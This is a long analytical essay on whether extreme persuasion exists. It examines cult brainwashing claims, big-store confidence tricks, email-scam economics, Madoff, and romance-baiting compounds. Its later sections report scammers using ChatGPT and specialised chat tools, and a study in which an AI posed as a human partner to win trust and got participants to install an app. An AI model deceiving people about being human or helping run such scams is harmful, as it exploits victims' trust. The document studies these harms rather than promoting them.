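Jonestown made the idea of brainwashing widely known. In the 1980s the American Psychological Association (APA) set up a task force under Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had studied former prisoners of war. In *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, Singer, Goldstein and colleagues argued that cults could lead people to make harmful decisions that they believed were freely chosen. The task force estimated that at least ten million Americans had been involved with such groups, at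 least briefly, within fifteen years. It also conceded that there were no reliable data for comparing rates of harm in cults with those in the rest of society.

The APA board responsible for the task force rejected its report in May 1987, saying it lacked scientific rigour and even-handedness. The board left the question of brainwashing open, saying it did not have enough information to take a position. Critics of the theory nevertheless often treat the rejection as the profession's verdict against it.

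James Richardson's *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions* (1993) set out the sociologists' case against brainwashing. Richardson pointed out that the classic studies were small. Lifton had 40 subjects and described only 11 in detail, and Edgar Schein, the other main researcher, had 15 American civilians whom China had imprisoned. Both found that the methods they studied mostly produced outward compliance, and only for a short time, even with captives. The cults were also small and lost members quickly. More than 57,000 people joined The Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, and about 3,000 adult members remained at the end. Richardson also argued that many members seek these groups out, and that most seem to benefit from joining.

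Richardson's figures, like Barker's, are evidence against the existence of a technique that works on almost anyone. They are weaker evidence against Zablocki's argument, which was about the few who stay. The finding about outward compliance offers little reassurance, because a group that wants unpaid work and silence needs only compliance.

Richardson also argued that the accounts of deprogrammed former members were not independent evidence for the brainwashing theory. Families hired deprogrammers to get relatives out of cults, sometimes by kidnapping them, and the deprogrammers taught those relatives that they had been brainwashed. This argument bears on the recent testimony too. In Dave and colleagues' survey, 74% of those asked about recovery named education about cults or coercive control as a key element, so many respondents had probably learned the vocabulary after they left. The objection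 applies less to answers about time sheets and unpaid work than to one respondent's remark, in the Parliament of Victoria's *Understanding the coercive practices of high-control groups*, that people "literally became a puppet".

Most scholars of new religions still reject brainwashing as an explanation of why people join. The CREST article calls the term widely discredited, though occasionally useful as a figure of speech for core members' deepening commitment. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing*, a 2020 article on the dispute within sociology, still treats brainwashing as a theory that researchers could develop. Massimo Introvigne, a long-standing opponent of the anti-cult movement, complains in *Global Anti-Cultism and the Return of "Brainwashing" Theories* (2026) that a discredited idea is coming back. According to Religion Watch's *Brainwashing's second act still targeting religion*,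 he and a colleague accuse Argentine prosecutors of treating volunteer work in religious communities as forced labour obtained by psychological coercion.

The Victorian committee tried to avoid the dispute by judging groups by their behaviour rather than their beliefs, although its list of harmful behaviours still includes "mind control". Its approach works best for behaviour outsiders can check. For example, a court can find out who holds a member's passport without deciding whether anyone has controlled the member's mind.

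### What this control needs

Being at Jonestown made a great difference on the last day of Peoples Temple. Dozens of members were in Georgetown, including Jones's sons, who were with the Temple's basketball team. They had heard the same sermons for years as the members at Jonestown. When the order to die reached them by radio, one member, Sharon Amos, obeyed, and her three children died with her. The others refused. Many of them were young and some had already lost faith in Jones, so they were not a random sample of members. But unlike the people at Jonestown, they had no guards or crowd around them and could walk out of the house.

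This kind of control also needs the help of other members. Jones could not have watched a thousand people himself, so members guarded the settlement and reported each other, and members silenced Christine Miller. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, an article by supporters of the theory, lists monitoring by peers, a shared world view and a system of sanctions among the things that make a person "deployable" by an organisation. An abusive partner can manage without helpers, but usually has only one household to watch.

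Material dependence is the easiest condition for an outsider to remove. Layton escaped after the Temple posted her to Georgetown, where American consular staff could give her a new passport and she could board a plane. An AI companion could give a lonely person attention at any hour, but it could not take away their passport without someone else's help.

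## How do confidence tricksters choose, cultivate and keep their marks?

Confidence tricksters rarely have that kind of hold over their victims. In the most profitable American swindles of the early twentieth century, they sent the victim home to fetch his savings and relied on him to come back. At home he could have talked to his wife, his banker or the police. His return is therefore better evidence of persuasion than the obedience of someone who cannot leave.

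The classic account of these swindles is *The Big Con* (Maurer, 1940). David Maurer, a linguist who studied criminal slang, learned how the swindles worked by talking to con men. He lists ten steps, which fall into five stages: finding the mark (the intended victim), gaining his confidence, letting him win, taking his money and getting rid of him.

An accomplice called the roper looked for well-to-do travellers, found out what they were worth and made friends with them. He then introduced the mark to a second man, the insideman, who explained how they could all make a lot of money dishonestly. CrimeReads' *The Evolution and Art of the Big Con* describes one version in which the mark met a disgruntled telegraph employee who could delay horse-race results, so that anyone who already knew the winner could bet on it at a local betting shop.

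Next the con men let the mark win a substantial sum, which they called the convincer. They worked out how much more he could raise and sent him home for it. When he came back and staked everything, he lost it through an apparent accident or misunderstanding. The con men then had to move him on quietly and make sure that the police did nothing. According to *The Big Con* (2023), a summary of Maurer's book, con men gave the local police a share of their takings and agreed to leave local people alone. They therefore looked for marks on trains and ships.

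This swindle screened out people who disliked the idea of a rigged bet. They would walk away early, before the con men had spent much on them. Con men had a saying that you can't cheat an honest man, which is false of fraud in general but describes this screening. The plan's dishonesty also isolated those who stayed, because a mark who went home for his savings could hardly ask his banker's advice about cheating a betting shop.

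### A crowd of accomplices

The betting shop and its customers were fake too. Con men called such a place a big store, and Maurer traces it to Ben Marks, a gambler who worked the streets of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in the late 1860s. Marks ran three-card monte, a game in which players try to pick the queen from three face-down cards, and he used accomplices, known as shills, to win small bets and draw others in. He had too much competition on the street, so he opened a shop with valuable goods in the window, all priced at a dollar. Customers who came in for the bargains found several lively card games going on, and Marks never sold any of the goods.

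Later stores were far more elaborate. A manager might fill a rented room with several dozen out-of-work con men, who placed bets, collected winnings and ignored the mark. Buck Boatwright, who ran fake prize fights in Missouri and Kansas around 1900, kept the stakes in a small safe against a wall. The mark could see bundles of banknotes going in, but not the second door at the back, through which an assistant took the money out and handed it to another shill to bet again. If the same $5,000 was bet ten times, the mark would think other people had bet $50,000.

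This is manufactured social proof. A scripted crowd has an advantage over a room full of real believers, because none of its members will have doubts. The mark had seen strangers bet heavily, had won money himself and had perhaps taken some of it away. If all that had been genuine, his conclusion would have been reasonable. The con men had given him false evidence and did not need to overpower his judgement, so his mistake does not show that they had the power to do so.

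Con men did need skill. Luc Sante, in an introduction to the 1999 edition, thinks that the best of them had enough intelligence and acting ability to reach the top of any profession. But Maurer's informants were the con men themselves, who had every reason to think highly of their own abilities. Maurer calls the forces they used on the mark "well-nigh irresistible", yet gives no count of the travellers who talked to a roper and went no further.

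### Why victims kept quiet

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1952) argued in *On Cooling the Mark Out* that the mark loses more than his savings. By joining in a sure thing, he has committed himself to the belief that he is shrewd. People who fear that they are not shrewd usually have excuses ready, such as never having had a fair chance, but the mark dropped his excuses as he became certain of winning. Once the money has gone, he has to accept without them that he was an easy victim.

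After the mark lost his money, one of the con men sometimes stayed behind as a "cooler" to console him. The cooler needed to have already become the mark's friend, so that he had a reason to stay. He could let the mark rage until he tired. He could also stall by suggesting that the money might not be lost, so that the mark got used to the loss before he was sure of it. Often the two sides reached an unspoken bargain in which the mark left without a fuss and nobody at home learned that he had been a fool.

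Goffman's essay offers a theory with examples, which he also used to explain how people take losing a job or a fiancé. His theory probably explains part of the marks' silence, but con men also used a cruder method. In Boatwright's kind of swindle, one of the boxers fell, spurting blood, and a supposed doctor pronounced him dead. Prize fights were illegal in most states, so the mark fled for fear of a manslaughter charge. Later teams staged a shooting with chicken blood. A mark who keeps quiet for fear of prison is responding to a threat, even if the threat is imaginary.

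Maurer reports that con men and police officials both estimated that about 90% of victims never complained. This can only be a guess, since nobody could count the victims who kept quiet, and it does not distinguish victims who were ashamed from those who were afraid or knew the police were complicit.

Silence also makes it hard to tell history from legend. Maurer admits that he changed details and sometimes credited dead con men with the exploits of living ones, and he left instructions to destroy his papers after his death. His account of the method is more trustworthy than any single anecdote, because many informants described the same steps. Victor Lustig, perhaps the most famous con man, is known for a story that he sold the Eiffel Tower to a scrap dealer in 1925. In the usual version, the dealer was too ashamed to go to the police, which would explain the lack of a complaint but also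 makes the story hard to check. Lustig went to prison in America in the 1930s, but for counterfeiting, which takes much less persuasion.

The case of J. Frank Norfleet, a Texas rancher who lost a fortune to a gang in 1919, is much better documented because he refused to keep quiet. The Christian Science Monitor's *A victim turns the tables on con men* reports that he publicised his humiliation and then went after the gang. Gizmodo's *How to Spot a Sucker from 50 Paces* recounts that within about a day, three apparently successful businessmen were courting him in the best hotels in Dallas, while his money seemed to grow by the hour. This closely matches Maurer's outline and shows how much effort the team put into a single man.

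### Why an unbelievable story can pay

A big store had to pay so many people that it made sense only for rich marks. Email fraudsters can approach millions of people for almost nothing, but until recently somebody still had to answer each reply. Their scam emails promise a share of a hidden fortune in return for an advance payment. In one online collection, 51% of the emails placed the fortune in Nigeria and another 34% elsewhere in West Africa, although most people by then associated such stories with fraud. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that the absurdity saves fraudsters work by putting off people who would reply, take up hours of their time and then see through the story.

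His model gives the expected profit as

profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

N is the number of people the fraudster could pursue, and d is the share of them who would eventually pay. The fraudster pursues a share t of the payers and a share f of everybody else. Each payer brings a net gain G, and each wasted pursuit costs C. Pursuing everyone (t = f = 1) is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

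If one person in a hundred would pay, then a payer has to bring in at least 99 times what a wasted conversation costs.

Suppose a fraudster can send a million people either a believable story or an outlandish one. The believable story draws 10,000 replies, and 100 of these people eventually pay $2,000 each. The outlandish story draws only 200 replies, but 50 of them pay. If it takes $50 of labour to deal with each reply, G is $1,950 and C is $50, so the fraudster needs at least 2.5% of the people who reply to pay. The believable story manages 1% and the outlandish one 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice depends on the cost of labour:

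| Labour cost per reply | Profit from the believable story | Profit from the outlandish story |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$300,000 | $90,000 |
| $20 | $0 | $96,000 |
| $10 | $100,000 | $98,000 |
| $1 | $190,000 | $99,800 |
| $0 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

At $50 per reply, the filter turns a heavy loss into a good profit, even though it drives away half the people who would have paid. Once labour costs fall to about $10 per reply, the filter is no longer worth using. The fraudster switches to the believable story and finds twice as many victims without becoming any more persuasive. The additional 50 victims were always vulnerable, but finding them had been too expensive.

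Herley's figures show how strong this protection can be. Suppose a fraudster, given one payer and one non-payer, can tell which is which 90% of the time, and gains nine times as much from a payer as he loses on anyone else. If one person in ten would pay, he makes the most money by pursuing about 82% of the payers. If only one in a hundred would pay, that share falls to 34%. If he lost nothing by pursuing non-payers, he would have no reason to leave anyone alone.

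Scam compounds have used captive workers, and increasingly AI, to cut the cost of conversation. A system that answered every reply for a fraction of a cent could make more money than the human it replaced, even if it were less persuasive. In the example, if it got only half as many payments from the believable story, it would still make $100,000, which is more than the human made at $50 per reply. Low costs would also weaken a defence that Herley discusses, wasting fraudsters' time with fake victims. At $50 per reply, 1,800 fake victims would wipe out the profit from the outlandish story, but at $1 it would take almost 100,000.

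Herley's model shows that an absurd story can be profitable, but not that fraudsters chose theirs for this reason. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. It suggests that friends and relatives copied the early Nigerian fraudsters, and that these imitators also found it easier to produce documents and accomplices near home. The two explanations are compatible, because people tend to copy whoever is making money, and a format could spread for Herley's reason without anybody understanding it. But if most of these emails come from beginners who earn nothing, the format doesn't need a clever explanation, although the arithmetic of labour costs still holds.

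### Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones and calls it profit. Advisor Perspectives' *Lessons from a Ponzi Scheme* (2016) puts the damage at about $18 billion and 50,000 victims. People heard about Madoff from friends and hoped he would take their money, so much of the selling happened without him.

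Madoff was Jewish, and according to Newswise, so was nearly everyone who received what investors saw as an invitation to invest with him. He recruited many clients at the Palm Beach Country Club, whose members had to give to charity, as *Madoff Scandal Rips Apart Close World of Jewish Philanthropy* in The Forward notes. Fraud that exploits a bond such as a shared religion is called affinity fraud. *Trust Busting* (2016), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the victims were heavily concentrated in certain areas, especially around Miami and in the north-east. They included many charities. They were not trying to cheat anybody, so the con men's saying that you can't cheat an honest man does not apply to them.

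Madoff's returns served as the convincer. They were unusually steady from year to year, and clients who asked for their money received it. *Trust Busting*, the full study, cites an estimate that about half of his clients lost no money, though the figure depends on how one treats the fictitious profits. Unlike the people hired to pose as winners in the big store, many of Madoff's clients had really made money, at the expense of later clients, and could sincerely recommend him to their friends.

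Some professionals saw through Madoff, mostly by checking his numbers. In *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, an email to an official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Markopolos (2009) gives a secondhand account of an investor who asked Madoff for his trading records, found that none matched the public record of options prices, and withdrew a large sum. Markopolos had worked out independently that the returns were impossible and had already sent the SEC his analysis three times. Knab (2008) reports in *Harry Markopolos submission to the SEC (November 7th 2005!)* that a partner at a Geneva investment firm reached the right conclusion from outside information alone. In internal emails, employees of another fund listed their reasons for doubt, including Madoff's secrecy, his auditor and the smoothness of his returns, according to the official findings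 quoted in Hedgeye's *Read It And Weep*.

The SEC itself did much worse. It received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and conducted three examinations and two investigations, according to parts of its inspector general's report reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. The Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized* reports that Madoff told investigators in 2006 that "some people feel the market". He also gave them the number of his account at the central depository where his trades would have left a record. He assumed they would call on Monday morning and it would all be over, but nobody called.

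Madoff could obviously lie well face to face. But he knew that a single telephone call would have exposed him, so his long success is at least as much evidence of the investigators' failure to check as of his charm. People with access to market data and the willingness to look at it could also avoid his fraud without being unusually resistant to persuasion.

### Who falls for fraud, and who pays again

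Madoff's methods were fairly typical of successful Ponzi schemes. In *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?*, Deason, Rajgopal and Waymire (2015) studied 367 schemes that lasted about four years on average. Schemes tended to last longer or take in more money when the fraudster shared a bond with the victims, targeted the elderly or paid other people to recruit. A fraudster can use all three methods without being eloquent. The sample comes from cases that the SEC pursued, so it leaves out any fraudsters who were good enough never to be caught. This kind of comparison also can't prove that the bond caused the success.

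Victims are also more varied than the stereotype of the lonely pensioner. The Finnish Ponzi scheme Wincapita took about 100 million euros from more than 10,000 people between 2003 and 2008. According to Advisor Perspectives, they included a military commander, professional athletes and company heads. The victims made up about 0.2% of Finland's population, though many other Finns presumably never heard of the scheme.

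Wood, Liu and colleagues tested scam letters by asking people how willing they would be to respond to an offer of a prize. Participants who saw a large benefit and little risk were the most willing, regardless of the persuasive techniques in the letter. In one experiment, an activation fee made people less willing, but a $10 fee had no more effect than a $5 one. The University of Plymouth's *Mass marketing scams* adds that age, loneliness and skill with numbers made no difference there. This suggests that the exact wording of a scam matters less than whether the reader wants the prize, but the evidence is weak because participants only stated an intention and risked no money. People who already felt like responding may also have rated the benefit as high to justify it.

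Fraudsters' own records show who paid without relying on what people say. American postal authorities seized the databases of four mail scams, two offering fake lotteries and sweepstakes and two offering psychic readings. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025) reports that 1,383,755 people paid these scams nearly 11.9 million times between 1999 and 2018. The average victim was 61 when they first paid. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024), which uses the same records, found that victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than those in their 50s, while victims under 30 were 24% less likely. The databases do not show who received letters and ignored them, so older people may simply have received more letters. That could reconcile these records with the experiment, in which everyone got an offer.

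Of these victims, 62% paid more than once. Fewer than one in ten paid more than 20 times, but those who did lost an average of $1,771 each and supplied 62% of the scammers' revenue. Individual payments stayed small, so the scammers made their money by getting the same people to pay often. Psychic scammers got about $20 the first time and about $32 each time after that, while sweepstakes scammers got around $23 each time.

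The records also show that an average of 201 days passed between the first payment and the second, but that among people who had paid more than 20 times, the later gaps were only about 20 days. Some of this difference may be a real change in behaviour, as victims fell deeper under the scammers' influence. But someone who paid every 201 days would need 11 years to make 21 payments, so the group with more than 20 payments consists mostly of people who paid often. The first payment may therefore have been more a sign of susceptibility than a cause of it.

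Fraudsters treat a past loss as a sign that someone may be worth targeting again. ConsumerAffairs' *If you have been a scam victim, you're likely to be targeted* reports that they buy, sell and share lists of past victims, and Herley mentions a follow-up scam that offers to recover the money lost in the first. Goffman's argument may explain why such an offer would tempt someone who should know better. A victim who pays the recovery fee can believe for a few more weeks that the money is not lost and that he or she was never a fool.

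## How do romance-baiting operations turn trust-building into routine work?

In a romance-baiting scam, scammers build a long online relationship with someone, as a lover or a friend, and then steer that person into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. People also call it pig butchering, because the scammers fatten victims up before taking their money. One worker can handle a hundred targets in a shift, whereas a big store might use dozens of con men on a single mark.

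Much of what outsiders know about these operations comes from people who worked in them. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, along with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held higher positions such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how the work is done than of what share of workers are there against their will.

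### Contact, trust and extraction

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker.

In the first stage, workers send out huge numbers of casual messages. Some pretend to have texted a wrong number, and others write from dating or social media profiles, often set up with identities bought for $70 to $100. Within the first few conversations, a worker has to learn the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely, keep raising doubts or don't warm to the worker. Workers ask the rest to move to an encrypted messaging app. They say the move is for privacy, but it prevents the original platform from detecting the fraud.

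In the second stage, which lasts weeks or months, workers message the target every day, take up the target's interests and pose as attractive, self-made and rich. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, a field chosen because most men wouldn't ask about the details. Workers bring up investing gradually, as advice from someone who has profited from it. If the target insists on a video call, the worker can use face-swapping software or bring in a stand-in for a few minutes.

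In the third stage, a senior worker takes over the most valuable victims and gets them to put money into a fake trading platform. One trafficked worker in Cambodia had heard that a replica site cost little more than $200. The first investments seem to grow, and victims can often withdraw some real money, which serves the same purpose as the convincer in a big store. Scammers then press them to invest more. When victims try to withdraw the rest, the scammers cite an invented fee, a frozen account or a "system error", and paying seems to be the way to get the money back. *Hello, is this Anna?* (2025), based on interviews with victims in several regions, found that scammers also returned to the same people repeatedly, which increased the victims' losses.

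A conversation recorded from the target's side shows how ordinary the talk can be. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, had an AI pose as Jason, a 53-year-old software engineer, and waited for scammers to approach him. A supposed Ukrainian beautician contacted him on Truth Social to praise his posts. Five days and about a dozen messages later, she asked to move to another app. On WhatsApp she sent morning greetings and photos, and chatted about meals and exercise. When Jason said he tried to go to bed by 23:00, she replied that she did so around 23:30. She mentioned reading about bitcoin in a magazine, and later offered to teach him to invest. On day 12 she pressed him to install a trading app. The researchers stalled until day 28, by which time she was telling Jason how worried she was about him.

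Spokoyny and colleagues suspect that people who answer such low-key messages are more vulnerable than average. If so, the opening message filters for vulnerable people, as Herley thought an absurd email does, but without putting off those who have heard of the fraud. The rest of the conversation needed patience more than insight, since a worker who knows nothing about beauty salons can still repeat a target's bedtime back to him.

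### A hundred conversations at once

Gressel and colleagues mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. About 260 of them (87%) worked only on the first two stages. The other 40 or so handled the extraction, strategy, money laundering and technical systems, so the number persuading victims to hand over money must have been fewer than 40. Other divisions may have had different proportions, but insiders generally described the same split between low-level workers who build trust and seniors who take the money.

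Operations train inexperienced workers quickly. A Malaysian survivor described copying and pasting scripted dialogue and getting lessons in giving the target "emotional value" and in a popular personality test. Their playbooks cover how to guide a conversation, answer objections and stay in character. Managers enforce quotas with threats of violence and charge workers inflated prices for basic amenities, so that they fall into debt. The operations keep their persuaders in place with the same methods that high-demand groups use to keep members.

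Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he played Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, reports that his instructions were to make each target fall in love within four days. "Everyone is a robot there," he said. In a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people, while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons.

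If his shift lasted 12 hours, each of 100 people got about seven minutes of his time. A Unification Church member could spend 30 hours with one guest over a weekend. At seven minutes a day, he would need more than eight months to give one target that much time. But Ella's targets couldn't see the other 99 conversations, and three short messages, at breakfast, lunch and bedtime, can make someone feel that she has been thinking of them all day.

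Several workers can also play Ella, and the senior worker who takes over inherits the trust the others have built. The victim trusts the character, so a manager can replace the worker who plays her.

This makes romance-baiting scams awkward evidence for the argument from exceptional persuaders. Novices do most of the talking, though the results can look like extreme persuasion because some victims lose everything they own to someone they have never met. Many of these novices came expecting a different job and can't leave, and they weren't chosen for their charm. The operation supplies the screening, the character, the script and the fake profits, so the work that remains is simple enough for a frightened beginner.

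These operations still depend on skill. Whoever wrote the playbooks may have been very good at manipulating people, and a playbook lets an operation copy that skill, at least roughly, to hundreds of workers. Insiders consistently said that operations entrust the extraction only to their most skilled people, because it requires improvising and reading the victim's reactions, and a mistake could waste weeks of work.

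It is hard to tell how much the seniors' skill adds because, like Persuader A, they deal only with people who have passed the screening, and these people also already trust Ella. An operation could measure this by assigning a random half of its trusting victims to novices. Managers who can see the takings presumably have some reason for not letting novices try, but their rank and pay also depend on the belief that novices would fail.

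Operations also pay for things that conversation can't provide, such as an attractive person on a video call. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes an advertisement from October 2026 offering a "model" $4,000 to $5,000 a month for night work in Pakistan. An analyst who has reviewed thousands of such advertisements says it fits the pattern for recruiting people, usually attractive women, to appear in romance scammers' video calls.

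### Large losses from a tiny yield

The FBI published its internet crime report for 2025 on 6 April 2026. Gizmodo's *Crypto Investment Scams Were the Most Costly Type of Fraud* puts reported losses to cryptocurrency investment scams at $7.2 billion, more than for any other kind of fraud. Some of these scams involve no relationship, so the figure doesn't measure losses to romance baiting. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, counts confidence and romance fraud separately, with losses of $929 million. If a woman puts her savings into a trading app that her online boyfriend recommends, her loss could plausibly be counted in either category.

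Many victims never report their losses. Consumers reported $12.5 billion in fraud of all kinds to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2024, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. The FTC estimates that fraud actually cost Americans nearly $200 billion that year, according to ABC News. If victims of romance-baiting scams report at a similar rate, their true losses are many times the reported ones. They could report even less often, because they also have to admit that the romantic partner they trusted never existed.

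It is much less clear how many people scammers approach to find one victim. Koorimannil smuggled out records showing that he contacted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a single month. If he talked to 100 people at a time, for four days each, he would have talked to about 750 in a month, or 1.5% of those he contacted.

No one seems to have published a count of contacts per paying victim, and Spokoyny and colleagues knew of no collection of transcripts that would allow one. A police case that Le reports allows a very rough guess. In October 2026, police in northern Vietnam charged 88 foreigners over a romance-scam operation that had started renting a hotel in June. The police estimated that it had taken nearly $2 million. If the average victim lost $20,000, there were about 100 victims, or roughly one for each person charged. If each of the accused contacted 50,000 people, as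 Koorimannil did in one month, the group approached about 44,000 people for every victim.

Both assumptions could be badly wrong. But even if each is off by a factor of ten in the direction that makes the yield look too low, the scammers would still have approached more than 400 people for each one who paid. That success rate is far lower than it would be if the scam worked on almost anyone.

A warning can also sometimes get victims out partway through a scam. In 2024 the FBI began looking for people who were in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam and telling them they were being scammed. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI had notified more than 8,000 people and reduced losses by more than $500 million, or about $60,000 per person. That figure depends on the FBI's guess about what people would otherwise have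 lost. If the guess is anywhere near right, a single outside warning, which residents of Jonestown had no way to receive, was often enough to undo weeks of daily messages.

### What the raids have changed

*Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (Wu, 2026) describes a site of about 197 acres where some 10,000 workers had scammed people around the world. Journalists who toured the area with the Thai military could read the workers' scripts.

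Governments took much more action against the industry in 2026. In September, American authorities moved against Xinbi Guarantee, an online marketplace for scammers, and froze $52 million in one day (Department of Justice, *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace*, 2026). The following month, an operation in West Africa rescued 117 trafficking victims and led to 28 arrests (Starks, *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation*, 2026). In November, the FBI announced that it had seized nearly $17 billion, dismantled more than 29 compounds and helped over 2,200 trafficked workers get home (Markovic, *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings*, 2026).

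Cambodia's government said in August 2026 that no compounds remained in the country, but Le found that operators had moved to hotels and apartments there and to countries as far away as Nigeria and Croatia. A Vietnamese investigator estimates that a 15-person operation costs less than $4,000 to set up, because scripts, stolen data and money laundering are for sale on Telegram. Le also reports that more of the workers now seem to be volunteers, some desperate and some attracted by the pay. Experienced managers post CVs that list the languages they speak and the size of the teams they have run.

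These operations have survived many arrests, but a consultant whom Le interviewed says that the Cambodian authorities mostly arrested forced labourers and left the owners and managers alone. The raids therefore show that operations can replace their novices, as the short training already suggested, but not whether an operation could do without its best people.

### Language models in the compounds

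Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a rough draft and asked ChatGPT to rewrite it in the style of, say, an upper-class professional. They also used it to translate messages into languages they didn't speak and to suggest replies to victims' messages. A few operations were trying out AI-written opening messages, or having one worker use AI to answer several victims at once.

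Nobody reported that AI was running the trust-building stage by itself. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. Their accounts date from 2025 at the latest, and Gressel and colleagues expected falling prices and raids on compounds to push operations towards automation. So far, raids have also pushed operations towards smaller premises and willing recruits, which may delay automation.

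By 2026 there was specialised software for this kind of work. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a report for the security research group C4ADS, examined tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One translates more than 100 languages. Its role-play chatbot stores what a user tells it about a profession and suggests replies, so someone with little schooling could pose as an engineer. Another tool gathers conversations from 15 platforms on one screen, drafts automatic replies and passes targets from one worker to another. It also tracks changes in the mood of targets' replies, so managers could see which workers were failing to win people over. Some of these details come from the developers' marketing and a job advertisement, so scammers may not use every feature.

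These tools do work that used to require people with particular skills. An operation targeting Brazilians once needed Portuguese speakers, but can now use anyone who can type. The tools also let managers read every conversation in Chinese and watch workers' screens, so AI in the compounds helps coerce workers as well as manipulate victims.

The FBI's figures can't show how much of the fraud depends on AI. HSToday reports 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, about 4% of the total. But victims can report only the AI they noticed, and someone who fell for Ella's well-translated messages would not know that software had written them.

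### A week with an AI and a human

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could do the second stage by itself. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

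Participants trusted the AI more. If they had trusted both kinds of partner equally, chance would produce a gap in the overall trust score at least this large about seven times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The AI scored higher on emotional trust and feelings of connection, but its leads on reliability and a scale of online trust could be due to chance. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. One called it a very good listener, and another found its company "almost addictive".

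Of the 22 participants who finished, 46% (presumably ten people) also complied with the AI's request to install an app, while 18% (presumably four) complied with the human's. This result is less firm than the one for trust. Whether chance could explain the gap depends on how many people complied with both requests, which can't be worked out from the two percentages. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, a standard test for paired answers gives a p-value of about 0.03. If none of them did, it gives 0.18, which is weak evidence of any difference.

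The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, which people at a university may have found more useful. A fairer test would have swapped the apps for half the participants. Participants also risked no money, and installing a free app for somebody you met through a university study is a very small favour compared with sending your savings to a stranger's trading platform.

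Ten of the 32 people who began the main study also dropped out, for lack of time or interest. If they had stayed and refused both requests, the compliance rates would have been 31% for the AI and 13% for the human operators.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who did this as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and are driven by fear of punishment, so the humans in the study probably did worse than a real operation would. The AI also had no other work and could restart a conversation whenever it flagged, so part of its advantage may have come from having more time rather than from better words. The study compared the AI with beginners and left out the senior specialists who take the money, so it isn't evidence of superhuman persuasion in any of the three senses.

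Beginners are still a relevant comparison because they do most of the work in a compound. To replace them, an operation needs an AI that performs as well as a trafficked worker at a lower cost, and senior workers can still handle the extraction. The models in the study are also well behind those available in late 2026.

Unlike users in research on AI companions, the participants in this experiment were not told that they were talking to an AI. Some had moments of suspicion during the week, however, and when the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which is plausible, since a partner's odd remarks make more sense once you know that it was a machine. Some participants may still have half known that they were talking to an AI, and felt safer opening up to it than to a human stranger.

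The rule of 15 minutes a day also removed the first stage of the scam, which is getting a stranger to reply. Real targets can ignore the message, and nearly all of the 50,000 people on Koorimannil's list presumably did. An AI that is better than a beginner at winning the trust of people who have agreed to talk to it might be no better at getting a reply.

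## How much of a demagogue's power comes from the demagogue?

Scammers and recruiters mostly work on one person at a time. A demagogue, a political leader who wins followers by playing on their fears and hatreds, speaks to thousands at once and can't tailor his words to each of them. Winning over a nation that way would be far better evidence of extreme persuasive power than anything that happens in a scam compound. Adolf Hitler is the usual example.

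The table gives the Nazi share of the vote at each national parliamentary election, with the approximate number of registered unemployed in the same month.

| Election | Nazi vote | Registered unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 1.3 million |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 3.0 million |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 5.4 million |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 5.4 million |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 5.6 million |

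Hitler was already a practised speaker in 1928, and four years later his party won fourteen times as large a share of the vote. A skill he already had can't by itself explain that increase. But the 1928 result isn't a fair test of his speaking, because several German states had banned him from addressing public meetings. Prussia, where about three in five Germans lived, lifted its ban only in November 1928, six months after the election.

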